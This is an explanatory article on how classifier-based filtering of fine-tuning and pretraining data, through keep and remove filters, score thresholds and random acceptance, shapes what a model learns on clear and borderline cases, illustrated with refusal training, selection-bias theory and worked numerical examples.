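# How filtering training data with a classifier changes what a fine-tuned model learns

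## How classifiers are used to choose training data

Fine-tuning takes a machine-learning model that already has general abilities and trains it further on a smaller set of examples, to teach it a particular skill or habit. A large language model is first pretrained to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. Developers then fine-tune it to follow instructions, solve mathematics problems or decline requests for help with a crime. The pool of possible examples is often too large for people to read, so many developers use a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories such as harmful and harmless, to choose which examples to use for fine-tuning.

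The most common method is supervised fine-tuning. Each training example pairs a prompt $x$ with an answer $y$, and training adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers, written $\theta$) to make that answer more probable after that prompt, by lowering the average loss $-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$. Developers often freeze the original weights and train a low-rank adapter, which consists of small matrices whose products are added to some of the model's large weight matrices. Switching the adapter off restores the original model. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero et al., 2026) uses the original model as a reference during training, to keep the new model's behaviour on harmless prompts close to the original's.

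### Scores, thresholds and errors

A classifier usually outputs a score, and somebody has to choose a threshold to turn that score into a decision. *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a page of a Google online course, uses the example of a spam detector that gives each email a score from 0 to 1, representing the probability that it is spam. Emails that score above the threshold are classified as positive (spam), and the rest as negative. If two emails score 0.99 and 0.51, a threshold of 0.5 sends both to the spam folder, while a threshold of 0.95 sends only the first.

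The threshold also settles which errors the classifier makes. Precision is the share of flagged examples that really are positive, and recall is the share of real positives that the classifier flags:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of true positives, $FP$ the number of false positives, and $FN$ the number of positives the classifier missed. If a pool holds 100 harmful prompts and a classifier flags 80 prompts, of which 60 are harmful, its precision is 75% and its recall is 60%. Raising the threshold tends to reduce false positives and increase missed positives, so precision and recall often move in opposite directions, as Google explains.

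A high score is easy to misread. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, study the quality filters that developers apply to pretraining text, a step in the making of GPT-3, LLaMA and PaLM. A classifier learns to tell a small set of good documents from ordinary web text, and developers keep the top-scoring fraction of the web text. If the classifier is as accurate as the data allow, the score of a document $x$ is

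$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{good}}(x)}{p_{\text{good}}(x) + p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

where the two terms are the probabilities of meeting that document in the good set and in the web text. Only their ratio matters, so a document can earn a high score by being rare on the web as well as by being common among the good documents. By the same reasoning, a prompt that a harm classifier scores at 0.99 is one that hardly ever turns up among harmless prompts. It need not be a typical harmful request. Clear cases, meaning examples that the filter scores with high confidence, also go by the name "prototypical", and the name fits them only loosely.

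### From a pool of candidates to a training set

In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) describe a pipeline for refusal training, which is fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. They take harmful and harmless prompts from an existing dataset, and a frozen copy of the model writes the candidate answers. Before each harmful prompt, the researchers add an instruction saying that the prompt is harmful and that the model should refuse. They leave the harmless prompts unchanged. A second model, Llama Guard 3, then classifies each prompt and answer together as safe or unsafe. The safe pairs, without the added instruction, form a fixed dataset, and the original model trains on it for three passes.

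The filter has a simple place in the mathematics. Lee and colleagues multiply the usual loss by an indicator:

$$-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\cdot \mathbf{1}\{\varphi(x,y)=1\}$$

The guard's decision is $\varphi$, and the indicator equals 1 for an accepted pair and 0 for a rejected one. A rejected pair therefore contributes nothing, so training neither pushes the model away from the rejected answer nor supplies a better answer to the same prompt.

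López-Ávila and colleagues obtain Llama Guard's yes-or-no verdict by comparing the scores it gives to "safe" and "unsafe" as its output. Other developers build a classifier for the job. The team behind the language model Apertus tested several classifiers on samples labelled by volunteers, chose one based on the model Qwen3-32B, and ran it over the whole fine-tuning dataset, according to *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026).

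The cutoff can be a fixed score or a fixed share of the pool. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) ranks the candidates and keeps the top proportion $p$, so an example that passes in one pool may fail in a better one. *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a fixed share is impractical when the developer does not know how much of the pool is harmful, and that a fixed score is hard to tune over a continuous range. It makes this argument in favour of its own method, which gives each example a learned weight instead of making a cut.

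### Keep filters and remove filters

A keep filter selects the examples that a classifier scores as showing a wanted property, while a remove filter deletes those scored as showing an unwanted property and leaves the rest for training. Keeping the safe answers amounts to deleting the unsafe ones if the classifier sorts every answer into one group or the other. But if the developer acts only on high-confidence scores, a remove filter leaves in the uncertain examples that a keep filter would exclude.

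If the developer sets the threshold at 0.9, the keep filter keeps only answers to which the classifier gives a probability of being safe above 0.9. The remove filter deletes only answers whose probability of being *unsafe* is above 0.9, so it keeps every answer with at least a 0.1 probability of being safe. The two filters therefore differ on answers whose probability of being safe is from 0.1 to 0.9, which the keep filter excludes and the remove filter retains. At a threshold of 0.5, they would choose the same examples, except for answers at exactly 0.5.

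A keep filter with a high threshold discards borderline cases and leaves the model with the clear ones, while a remove filter with a high threshold takes out only clear cases of the unwanted property and lets borderline ones into training. Lowering the remove filter's threshold catches more of the borderline cases but can also remove more wanted text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which concerns pretraining, describes a setting with very high recall and low precision that removes nearly all of the unwanted text and most of the wanted text. At any threshold, the fraction of unwanted examples that remains is one minus the recall, as in the simulated filters of *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025).

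### Four meanings of "borderline"

Researchers call an example borderline for at least four reasons, and a prompt can be borderline for only one of them.

Filters select data by classifier score, and a prompt can get an uncertain score even when people find it clearly safe or clearly harmful. For *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) trained three small classifiers on a tenth of a public safety dataset, scored the rest, and had people label the prompts whose average predicted probability of harm was between 0.35 and 0.65. One of these prompts casts the model as a sharpshooter in a dystopian future, then asks for tips on hitting targets in the video game PUBG. Its human label was "completely safe". Another asks for an insult for someone with a hairy back, and its label was "completely harmful". When two people labelled the same prompt, both chose "completely harmful"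 in 23.9% of pairs and both chose "completely safe" in 15.6%.

Other prompts lie close to the true boundary of the concept, meaning that a small edit changes the right response. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that use the vocabulary of unsafe ones, along with 200 unsafe counterparts. For example, a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program, becomes unsafe when "a person" replaces "a Python process". Readers can easily tell the two versions apart, and a good classifier could score them near 0 and near 1, far from any threshold. A weaker classifier that reacts to the word "kill" might confidently flag both. *XSTest* is designed to catch over-refusal, which is refusing harmless prompts like the Python question. A developer can also choose where the boundary lies. López-Ávila and colleagues want a model that answers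 a factual question about the Australian Border Force's role in a 2020 refugee policy but refuses to write a condemnation of it, which another developer might well allow.

A filter's score for a prompt does not show how difficult the prompt is for the model being trained. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for a way into a neighbour's Wi-Fi without the password. One model declines, and another starts listing steps. The request is a hard example for the model that complies and an easy one for the model that declines, whatever score a filter gives it. In a test of 6,000 prompts on seven open models, 509 prompts drew a harmful answer from at least one model. Of those, 159 drew harmful answers from exactly one model and only 18 from all seven. The source datasets label 53% of the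 prompts malicious, but that figure is not directly comparable with these results, because in two of the four datasets the label refers to attempts to override a model's instructions. The differences among the seven models do not depend on those labels.

Some prompts are ambiguous even to people. Ferrao and colleagues' collection includes a request, supposedly for a study of humour, for a comedy sketch that uses misdirection and seems to deal with refugees. Its label was "uncertain harmful". Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, separate three causes of disagreement over such labels: people misunderstand the task, the written policy leaves room for interpretation, or people hold different values. Misunderstandings add wrong labels to the training data, known as label noise, but a right answer still exists. If the policy is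 vague or people's values differ, there may be no agreed answer for a classifier to learn. The classifier can still be confident if the people who labelled its training data happened to favour one answer.

A pipeline can also make the four properties hard to tell apart. When the model writes its own refusals, as in *ThinkSafe*, a prompt is dropped from the training set if the model complies despite the added instruction, because there is then no acceptable answer to train on. López-Ávila and colleagues call these prompts the drop set. A dropped prompt may be flagrantly harmful, and the guard was right to reject the answer, but the prompt is missing because it was hard for the model. The term "borderline case" is best kept for an example whose filter score is near or just below the threshold, and "hard example" for one that the model tends to get wrong.

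### A claim in two parts

The indicator in the loss suggests a simple expectation about keep filters. The accepted examples change the model and the rejected ones contribute nothing, so one would expect the model

1. to learn the trained behaviour on clear cases, and
2. to behave on borderline cases as it did before fine-tuning.

Part 2 does not follow from the loss alone. All prompts pass through the same weights, so an update that makes refusal more likely after one prompt can make it more likely after others.

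Testing part 1 requires clear cases (examples the filter scores highly) that the model has not trained on. If the fine-tuned model shows the behaviour on these no more often than the original model did, it has not learned the clear cases, which is evidence against part 1. Success on the training examples proves little, since the model may have memorised them.

Testing part 2 requires giving the same borderline prompts to the model before and after fine-tuning. Any change larger than the variation between repeated training runs counts against part 2. More refusals of harmful borderline requests would mean that the model had generalized beyond the cases in its training data, while more refusals of harmless ones would mean that it had overgeneralized. If the fine-tuned model did worse on borderline cases than on clear ones, that would not settle the question, because it may have improved on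 both. Comparing it with a model trained on the unfiltered pool would not settle it either, because that comparison measures what was lost by filtering, not whether borderline behaviour changed.

The borderline prompts in such a test have to score near the filter's own threshold. A change on *XSTest* prompts shows what happened near the boundary of harm, which is relevant to part 2 only to the extent that those prompts also score near the threshold. The choice of judge also affects the result. López-Ávila and colleagues use the same classifier, WildGuard, to filter the training answers and to count refusals afterwards. This is common, but it means that the filter's systematic errors can recur unnoticed in the measurement.

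For a remove filter, the claim is reversed because the clear cases are missing from training and the borderline ones are present. The claim is then that the model does not learn the unwanted property in its clear form, but behaves on borderline cases like a comparison model trained on the unfiltered pool. The first part is false if the remaining examples are enough to teach the property in full, and the second is false if removing the clear cases also changes how the model behaves on borderline ones.

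## What a score threshold keeps and discards

A single formula describes what a fixed threshold does to a dataset. Let $p(x)$ be the density of examples in the pool (how common each kind of example is), $s(x)$ the classifier's score and $\tau$ the threshold. A keep filter then produces training data with the density

$$p_{\text{kept}}(x) = \frac{p(x)\cdot \mathbf{1}\{s(x)\ge \tau\}}{Z}, \qquad Z = P\big(s(x)\ge\tau\big)$$

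As in the *ThinkSafe* loss, the indicator drops the rejected examples. $Z$ is the share of the pool that passes, and dividing by it makes the remaining density add up to 1. A remove filter reverses the indicator.

A score threshold removes every example that scores below it, however common those examples were in the pool, and doesn't change the relative proportions of the rest. If one kind of passing example was twice as common as another in the pool, it is still twice as common in the training set. With a threshold of 0.95, an example that scores 0.99 has the same weight as one that scores 0.96.

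The pool is the text that reaches the classifier, which earlier steps may already have filtered. *Olmo 3* (2025) took most of its pretraining text from Common Crawl, a large public copy of the web. Simple rules, such as blocking certain web addresses and dropping pages with fewer than five sentences, removed 76% of that data.

### A worked example

Suppose that each example is a single number $x$. The wanted examples, or positives, follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The negatives follow one with mean −1 and the same spread, and the pool holds equal numbers of both. At any value of $x$, positives are $e^{2x}$ times as common as negatives, so the most accurate possible classifier gives the score

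$$s(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2x}}$$

A threshold of 0.5 puts the cut at $x=0$. A threshold of 0.95 requires positives to be 19 times as common as negatives, which puts the cut at $x=\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 19\approx 1.47$.

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the pool kept | 50% | 16% |
| Share of positives kept (recall) | 84% | 32% |
| Share of kept examples that are positive (precision) | 84% | 98% |
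| Mean of the kept positives | 1.29 | 2.12 |
| Standard deviation of the kept positives | 0.79 | 0.52 |

The stricter filter removes nearly all the wrong examples, but it also skews which positives remain. Positives have a mean of 1 in the pool and 2.12 in the training set, a value that only 13% of the pool's positives exceed. Those in the training set are also about half as spread out. The model therefore trains on a narrow sample from the high end of the range, with no positives at the pool mean of $x=1$.

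Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.95 discards mostly good data. The discarded examples, which lie between $x=0$ and $x=1.47$, are 77% positive and include 52% of all positives. Keeping them would also add 15% of all negatives to the training set.

The same cut works poorly as a remove filter. Suppose the positives are now the unwanted examples and the developer deletes everything that scores 0.95 or more. This removes the clearest 32% of the unwanted examples. The remaining 68% have a mean of 0.48, and the unwanted share of the training data falls only from 50% to 41%.

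These figures assume that a score of 0.95 means a 95% probability. Neural networks' scores are often overconfident, and Odonnat, Feofanov and Redko (2024) observe in *Leveraging Ensemble Diversity for Robust Self-Training* that the problem gets worse when the classifier's labelled examples are unrepresentative. If a classifier ranks every example correctly but doubles the exponent, giving $1/(1+e^{-4x})$, its 0.95 threshold falls at $x=0.74$, where the true probability is 81%. With the same threshold, the filter is now considerably looser, keeping 60% of the positives at a precision of 94%.

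### Sample selection bias

Statisticians call this kind of distortion sample selection bias, which occurs when the process that selects cases for a sample makes the sample unlike the population. It is a familiar problem in surveys because people choose whether to respond. In 1979, the economist James Heckman published a correction that estimates each observation's probability of entering the sample and uses the estimate to adjust a linear regression. *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias* (Zadrozny, 2004) defined the problem for machine-learning classifiers.

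Let $y$ be the label or answer that belongs with $x$, and let $K=1$ mean that an example enters the sample. The biased sample then has the distribution

$$P(x,y\mid K=1)=\frac{P(K=1\mid x,y)}{P(K=1)}\,P(x,y)$$

The threshold formula is a special case, in which the chance of entering is 1 or 0 depending on the score.

The consequences depend on what the selection looks at. If a filter reads only the prompt, then $P(K=1\mid x,y)=P(K=1\mid x)$, and it follows that

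$$P(y\mid x,K=1)=P(y\mid x)$$

The filter changes how often each value of $x$ appears, but for any value that still has examples, the distribution of $y$ stays the same. In the worked example, 98% of the examples at $x=2$ are positive in both the pool and the training set.

The guard model in *ThinkSafe* evaluates the prompt and answer together, so the accepted answers to a given prompt are not a representative sample of what the model wrote. Zadrozny concludes that when selection depends on both the input $x$ and the output $y$, nobody can recover the original relation between them from the selected sample without knowing more about what controlled the selection. This isn't a problem in refusal training, because the developer wants to replace the original answers.

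Selecting examples on $x$ alone can be harmless. Zadrozny generated 1,000 points from a logistic curve, which gives the probability of a positive label at each $x$, and kept points with higher $x$ more often. A logistic regression fitted to the kept points recovered the same curve, even though few points remained at the low end. In a second test, on the Adult dataset, people under 30 were nine times as likely as older people to enter the training set. The error this added to logistic regression shrank as the training set grew. For naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent once the label is known, adding more of the biased data increased the error.

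The good result for logistic regression depends on the synthetic data coming from a curve of the kind the method fits, and on every point $x$ having a probability of selection greater than zero. Zadrozny states the second condition explicitly. A hard threshold violates it because points below the cut have zero probability of selection.

### Why reweighting cannot restore the missing cases

The standard repair for selection bias is importance weighting, which counts each surviving case more heavily the less likely it was to survive:

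$$w(x)=\frac{P(K=1)}{P(K=1\mid x)}$$

Zadrozny uses records of gifts to a charity to show how selection can bias an average and how weighting can correct it. The average gift in the full data is 15.62. Donors fall into eight income levels, and Zadrozny keeps those in the lower four with probability 0.3 and those in the upper four with probability 0.9, for an overall rate of 0.6. Richer donors gave more, so the average among the donors kept is too high. Weighting each lower-income donor by 0.6/0.3 = 2 and each higher-income donor by 0.6/0.9 ≈ 0.67 corrects this. Over 1,000 random selections, the weighted estimates averaged 15.62, with slightly more variation than the uncorrected ones.

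If lower-income donors had had no chance of being selected, the sample would have contained none of them, and no weight could have corrected for their absence. In *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*, Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008) rule this out by assuming that every point that can occur has a non-zero probability of selection.

With a hard cut, importance weighting leaves the relative weights of the training examples unchanged. Every example above the threshold had a selection probability of 1, so each gets the same weight, $Z$, which is 0.16 in the worked example.

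Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, prove the general result. They compare the true average loss $R(f)$ of a model $f$, over all the cases it will meet, with the weighted training loss $J(f)$. If the training data cover every kind of case that the model will meet, the two are equal. If some cases have no counterpart in training, then

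$$R(f)=J(f)+\text{(the contribution of the uncovered cases)}$$

and, because the last term is positive, $J(f)$ is too small for every possible model. Training minimizes a quantity that leaves those cases out. At a threshold of 0.95 in the worked example, they make up 84% of the pool.

A small demonstration by Fang and colleagues shows that the omission is not always harmful. They spread red and blue points over a grid of four squares and trained a classifier on only the left two. With one arrangement of the colours, importance weighting still produced a good boundary across the whole grid, but with another it failed completely. The training data don't determine which arrangement holds on the right, so success there depends on how the classifier extends the pattern from the left. As a remedy, they propose adding a few examples from the missing region directly to the training set.

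*General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) points out that in a region where the training distribution has zero probability, the conditional probability of $y$ given $x$ is undefined, not just hard to estimate. The filtered data therefore imply no answer, right or wrong, for a prompt in that region.

### Hard cuts, top shares and random acceptance

A developer can select the highest-scoring examples in a pool in several ways, which treat borderline cases differently. The two simplest are to keep every example above a fixed score and to keep a fixed share of the pool, starting from the top.

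The worked example shows that a fixed cut and a top-fraction rule can select very different examples when the pool changes. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, a cut at 1.47 and a rule that keeps the top 16% select the same examples, at 98% precision. If only 10% of the pool is positive, the fixed cut keeps 3.8% of it, at 84% precision. Keeping the top 16% of that pool lowers the cut to about 0.30 and precision to 47%, so more than half of the selected examples are negatives.

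Keeping a top share of documents also means keeping them however low their scores are. Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, trained a text-quality classifier on Nordic languages and applied it to French web text. The 90th percentile of its scores was 0.027. Keeping the top tenth would include a document that scored 0.03, while a fixed threshold of 0.5 would reject it and nearly everything else. The ranking was still useful, since a language model trained on the French text this classifier selected had a higher average benchmark score than one trained on text selected by a classifier built for French.

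The third method, random acceptance, gives every example a chance that rises with its score. The best-known case is the web filter for GPT-3, which OpenAI described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). Its classifier was a logistic regression that learned to tell curated text, including Wikipedia and books, from raw Common Crawl. For each document, the filter drew a random number from a Pareto distribution, in which small values are common and large ones rare, and kept the document if

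$$\text{Pareto}(\alpha) > 1-s(x), \qquad \alpha = 9$$

The documentation of NumPy, the software library that supplied the random numbers, gives the density of this distribution as $\alpha/(t+1)^{\alpha+1}$ for $t\ge 0$. The chance that a draw exceeds $t$ is therefore $(1+t)^{-\alpha}$, and substituting $t=1-s$ gives the chance of keeping a document with score $s$:

$$P(\text{keep}\mid s)=(2-s)^{-9}$$

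| Score | Kept by a hard cut at 0.95 | Kept by GPT-3's rule | Weight needed to undo GPT-3's rule, relative to a score of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.2% | 512 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 2.6% | 38 |
| 0.9 | 0% | 42% | 2.4 |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 1 |

OpenAI said it chose $\alpha=9$ to take mostly high-scoring documents while still including some that were unlike the curated text. Every document has some chance of being kept, so importance weighting could in principle undo the filtering. But a kept document that scores 0 would need a weight of 512, and a handful of such documents would dominate the result. Liu and Ziebart (2014) warn in *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias* that, with a finite amount of data, reweighting suffers large estimation errors when the selection bias is strong, even if no probability is zero. Random acceptance does still give the model a small number of low-scoring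 examples to learn from.

More recent pipelines use the scores in finer steps. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) adopts a scheme from *Olmo 3* that divides web text into twenty quality tiers and sets how many times the model sees each tier during training. The classifier must therefore rank documents reliably over the whole range of scores, not only near the threshold, as with a single cut. In the report's tests, the best setting kept the top three tiers at the smallest training scale and the top six at the largest scales.

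### What strict filtering did to models trained on web text

Nait Saada and colleagues, at Apple and the University of Oxford, measured how making a quality filter stricter affects a model. Nearly all of their experiments are on pretraining, where the model starts from random weights, but they are still the most direct evidence of how changing the threshold affects a model's performance on high-scoring and low-scoring text.

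As the earlier formula for their score shows, it depends only on the likelihood ratio $r(x)=p_{\text{good}}(x)/p_{\text{web}}(x)$ between a reference set of good documents and ordinary web text. A threshold therefore keeps the web documents for which $r(x)$ is at least some cutoff $c$. Because $p_{\text{web}}(x)=p_{\text{good}}(x)/r(x)$, the density of the kept documents can take two equivalent forms:

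$$p_{\text{kept}}(x)\;\propto\;\mathbf{1}\{r(x)\ge c\}\;p_{\text{web}}(x)\;=\;\frac{\mathbf{1}\{r(x)\ge c\}}{r(x)}\;p_{\text{good}}(x)$$

The first repeats the selection formula, and the second compares the kept data with the reference set. The filter removes reference-like documents below the cutoff. Relative to the reference set, documents just above the cutoff are the most over-represented, and the weight declines as the ratio grows. The filter therefore selects within the reference distribution as well as within the web.

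The researchers filtered web text from RedPajama-V2 using several reference sets, including OpenOrca (three million instruction-and-answer documents) and KnowledgePile (a million documents rich in factual knowledge). For each reference set, they trained a logistic regression, kept the top-scoring fraction of the web text, and trained models with 350 million parameters on about 8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They tried a range of fractions, always keeping enough text to train without repeating any.

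They then measured accuracy on ARC-Easy, a benchmark of science questions. Accuracy generally rose as the filter became stricter, but with OpenWebMath, a reference set of mathematical web pages, it dropped when the filter became too narrow. They also measured the model's loss on the reference documents, which is lower when the model predicts them better. If filtering brings the training data closer to the reference set, this loss should fall steadily as the filter becomes stricter.

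For most reference sets, moderate filtering lowered the model's loss on the reference documents, but strict filtering raised it again. With OpenOrca or KnowledgePile as the reference, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the reference documents worse than a model trained on unfiltered web text. ARC-Easy was the only reference set for which the loss kept falling as filtering became stricter.

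Suppose the two bell curves have means of 1 for the reference set and −1 for the web text. Keeping roughly the top 6% of the web text raises its mean to 1, matching the reference set. Keeping only the top 1% raises it to 1.67, higher than the mean of the reference set it was meant to resemble.

Nait Saada and colleagues looked for the source of the rising loss by sorting KnowledgePile's documents into deciles by filter score and measuring the loss on each. As the filter became stricter, the loss fell steadily on the top decile but rose sharply on the bottom one. The overall loss is U-shaped because it averages over deciles whose losses move in opposite directions.

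We would expect this pattern from the first formula. A stricter filter supplies more text like the top-scoring reference documents and removes text like the bottom-scoring ones, so the model gets better at the first kind and worse at the second. A low score meant that similar documents were relatively common on the web. It did not mean that the document was bad, since all ten deciles came from a set that the researchers had chosen as good.

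On the benchmarks, the distortion helped. Nait Saada and colleagues argue that reference documents that look like ordinary web text are likely to be the poorer ones, because the web contains so much noise. They also found that the top deciles lay closer to the benchmark questions in an embedding space, which places texts with similar content near one another. Two further comparisons support the conclusion that benchmark accuracy does not require a close match to the reference set:

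- They built a large reference set by taking the top 20% of the web text according to a filter based on OpenOrca. A model trained directly on this set scored 50.1% on ARC-Easy. They then used the set as the reference for a second filter and kept the top 1%, and a model trained on the result scored 53.8%.
- They tried importance sampling, which picks web documents so that the selection matches the reference set as a whole. With OpenOrca as the reference, it gave a lower loss on the reference documents than quality filtering did, and lower benchmark accuracy.

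The study's one fine-tuning experiment is consistent with this. The researchers fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on whole reference sets and on the top decile of each, using equal numbers of tokens. Training on the top decile of KnowledgePile improved performance on ARC-Easy, while the full set did not show the same alignment with that benchmark.

A high score still did not guarantee good training material. In another experiment, the researchers grouped web documents into bands by score, trained models on separate bands, and tested every model on every band. Models trained on documents with middling scores predicted the top 5% better than models trained on that top 5%, and predicted the bottom 30% better than models trained on that bottom 30%. The researchers suggest that the middle bands may be more diverse. These results differed from a comparison in which they shuffled the words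 of some documents, where training on cleaner text usually improved predictions even on dirtier text.

These results are only partly relevant to the claim that a model stays unchanged on borderline cases. A model trained from random weights has no earlier behaviour to preserve, so a higher loss on the bottom decile means that it learned less about such text than it would have with a looser filter. Fine-tuning starts from a model that may already handle borderline cases well. The results also measure only how well a model predicts text, which does not show whether it would refuse a request.

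### When the score measures something else

The formulas treat the score as given. A classifier can use any feature that separates its two sets of training examples, and some of those features have little to do with the property the developer wants.

Nait Saada and colleagues found that a classifier gave higher scores to short documents when its reference was OpenOrca, whose documents are shorter than those in the web collection. The bias persisted when the researchers chose the OpenOrca documents by length, and it disappeared only when they sampled web documents of matching length. The classifier that used KnowledgePile as its reference did not have this bias. A filter with this flaw would discard good long documents, and a developer who saw only the scores would mistake them for borderline cases.

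Style can have the same effect. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) examines three classifiers that rate how educational a web page is, usually from 0 to 5. One of them selected the documents for FineWeb-Edu, a widely used pretraining dataset. The researchers had a language model rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia articles, with instructions to change the presentation but not the information, and then scored both versions.

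All three classifiers gave the rewritten versions higher scores on average. The average from the FineWeb-Edu classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the averages from the two classifiers from the NemoCurator project rose by slightly more than 0.4. According to the paper's summary, with a threshold of 3, the change in style would move about 7% of the documents from discarded to kept under the FineWeb-Edu classifier. The detailed results give 6% for that classifier and just over 7% for one of the NemoCurator classifiers. The rewriting was automatic and may have introduced some inaccuracies, so the researchers regard the figures as approximate.

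Part of the problem comes from the labels. The classifiers learned from ratings by a larger language model. When Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked people to rate 100 documents by the same criteria, the human ratings averaged 0.77 points lower. These were the documents whose scores had changed most after rewriting, so the gap could be smaller for ordinary web pages.

Subject matter also affected the scores. When the researchers sorted web text into 26 subject areas, science was among the highest-scoring, and a threshold of 3 or 4 clearly over-represented some areas. Rewriting the text raised the average score in every area. Filtering by score can therefore leave gaps in the topics and styles the training data covers, and a model may lack examples of a subject even though the pool contained plenty of good pages about it.

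Filtering by a proxy for quality tends to do more harm as the filter gets stricter. In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, Gao (2021) applied GPT-3's random rule at six settings. The loosest discarded 41% of the documents and the strictest 93%, compared with about 98.7% for the original GPT-3 filter. Gao trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 40 gigabytes of text from each setting, so the amount of data was constant. As the filter got stricter, average accuracy over 13 tasks rose and then fell, and the strictest filter was not the best on almost every task.

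Gao attributes the decline to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people optimize for it. At extremely high scores, a growing proportion of documents score well because of superficial features. To test this, Gao trained a second classifier to recognize text that resembled published books. If the quality filter favoured good writing in general, the share of book-like text should have risen as the filter became stricter. Instead, it stayed roughly level until the filter was discarding around 60% of the documents, then fell sharply. The share of text resembling medical abstracts followed a similar pattern but began to fall earlier. The filter was favouring text that resembled its reference set of web pages.

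Accuracy kept rising under strict filters for most of the reference sets that Nait Saada and colleagues tried, so the decline Gao found is not universal. The two studies used different classifiers and reference sets, and Gao did not expect the exact thresholds to carry over to other classifiers or tasks. Nait Saada and colleagues also found no clear trend, beyond the noise, between the best fraction to keep and the amount of computation, in contrast to the widening selection in *Beam Model Technical Report*.

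Training a filter on harder comparisons can improve it. Turki and colleagues trained a new classifier using documents that a preliminary classifier had placed between the 50th and 75th percentiles as negative examples. Many of these documents were fluent but uninformative. This improved the results in French and Spanish, but they could not determine whether their classifiers detected the quality of a text or formatting habits that good sources share across languages.

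## How training on clear cases affects other cases

The filter removes unclear prompts and their answers from the training data, but the fine-tuned model still has to respond to such prompts. Training on the clear cases can change these responses too, and whether it does depends as much on the model as on the data.

### How one example changes the answer to another

Consider a model that chooses between refusing and complying. For each prompt $x$ it computes a number $z(x)$, called a logit, and converts it into a probability of refusing, $p(x)=1/(1+e^{-z(x)})$. Each training prompt $x_i$ has a label $y_i$, which is 1 if the model should refuse and 0 if it should comply.

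Training moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Example $x_i$ contributes $-\eta\,(p(x_i)-y_i)\,\nabla_\theta z(x_i)$ to that step. Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and $\nabla_\theta z(x_i)$ lists how strongly the logit responds to each weight. To find the effect on some other prompt $x$, multiply the step by that prompt's own list of responses. Adding up the contributions gives

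$$\Delta z(x)\;\approx\;-\eta\sum_i K(x,x_i)\,\big(p(x_i)-y_i\big),\qquad K(x,x_i)=\nabla_\theta z(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta z(x_i)$$

The factor $K$, known as the neural tangent kernel, measures similarity. It is large when the same weights affect both logits in the same way.

Excluding a borderline prompt removes its own term from this sum but leaves the terms for the kept examples. The prompt's logit therefore still changes unless the kept examples are dissimilar to it, the model already fits them, or their contributions cancel.

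*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on how training examples affect one another, demonstrates the effect with handwritten digits. After one training step on an image of a 4, a network gives the answer "4" a higher probability for other 4s and for 9s, which look similar. Its answers for 0s hardly change. The thesis also follows a mislabelled example through training. At first, similar examples with correct labels move the model's answer for it toward the right one. As the model comes to fit those examples, their influence fades, and the example's own wrong label has more effect. A case excluded by a keep filter has no label in training, so training affects the model's answer for it only through similar examples, all of which are clear cases.

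A language model has a logit for each of many thousands of tokens instead of a single logit, but the update has the same form. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, use this update to explain a kind of hallucination in which a fine-tuned model answers one question with phrases or facts from the training answer to another. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies it to over-refusal, but only for the first token of an answer, because later tokens also depend on the earlier tokens in the answer.

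The formula is an approximation for small steps, and $K$ can change during training. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) tested 14 language tasks and found that fine-tuning often behaved as if $K$ were fixed, provided the input included a meaningful prompt. Its theory applies only to early training. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig et al., 2025) shows that fine-tuning amounts to learning with this kernel if a penalty keeps the weights near their starting values. But *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith et al., 2025) points out that networks learn in distinct stages, and that the influence of one example on another changes between them. The formula is therefore more reliable for the first steps of fine-tuning than for the end of a long run.

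### Examples the model already fits

The term $p(x_i)-y_i$ is the gap between the model's current answer and the label. Suppose the label is 1. If the model already gives the right answer a probability of 0.99, the gap is −0.01. If it gives 0.6, the gap is −0.4. At equal similarity, the example at 0.99 therefore pushes other answers 40 times less than the one at 0.6. (Popular optimizers such as Adam rescale the combined step, so the ratio describes the relative weight of two examples in a batch, not the size of the step.)

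A model can still learn a lot from clear cases that score 0.99, because that score is the filter's confidence, while $p(x_i)$ is the probability given by the model being trained. A guard model may be 99% sure that a request is harmful when the model in training refuses it only 10% of the time. The gap is then −0.9, so the example produces a large update. In self-training, a model trains on its own most confident answers, so the two kinds of confidence are the same. Such a filter selects the examples the model has least to learn from, although, according to the theory of data pruning, these are still the best ones to keep under some conditions.

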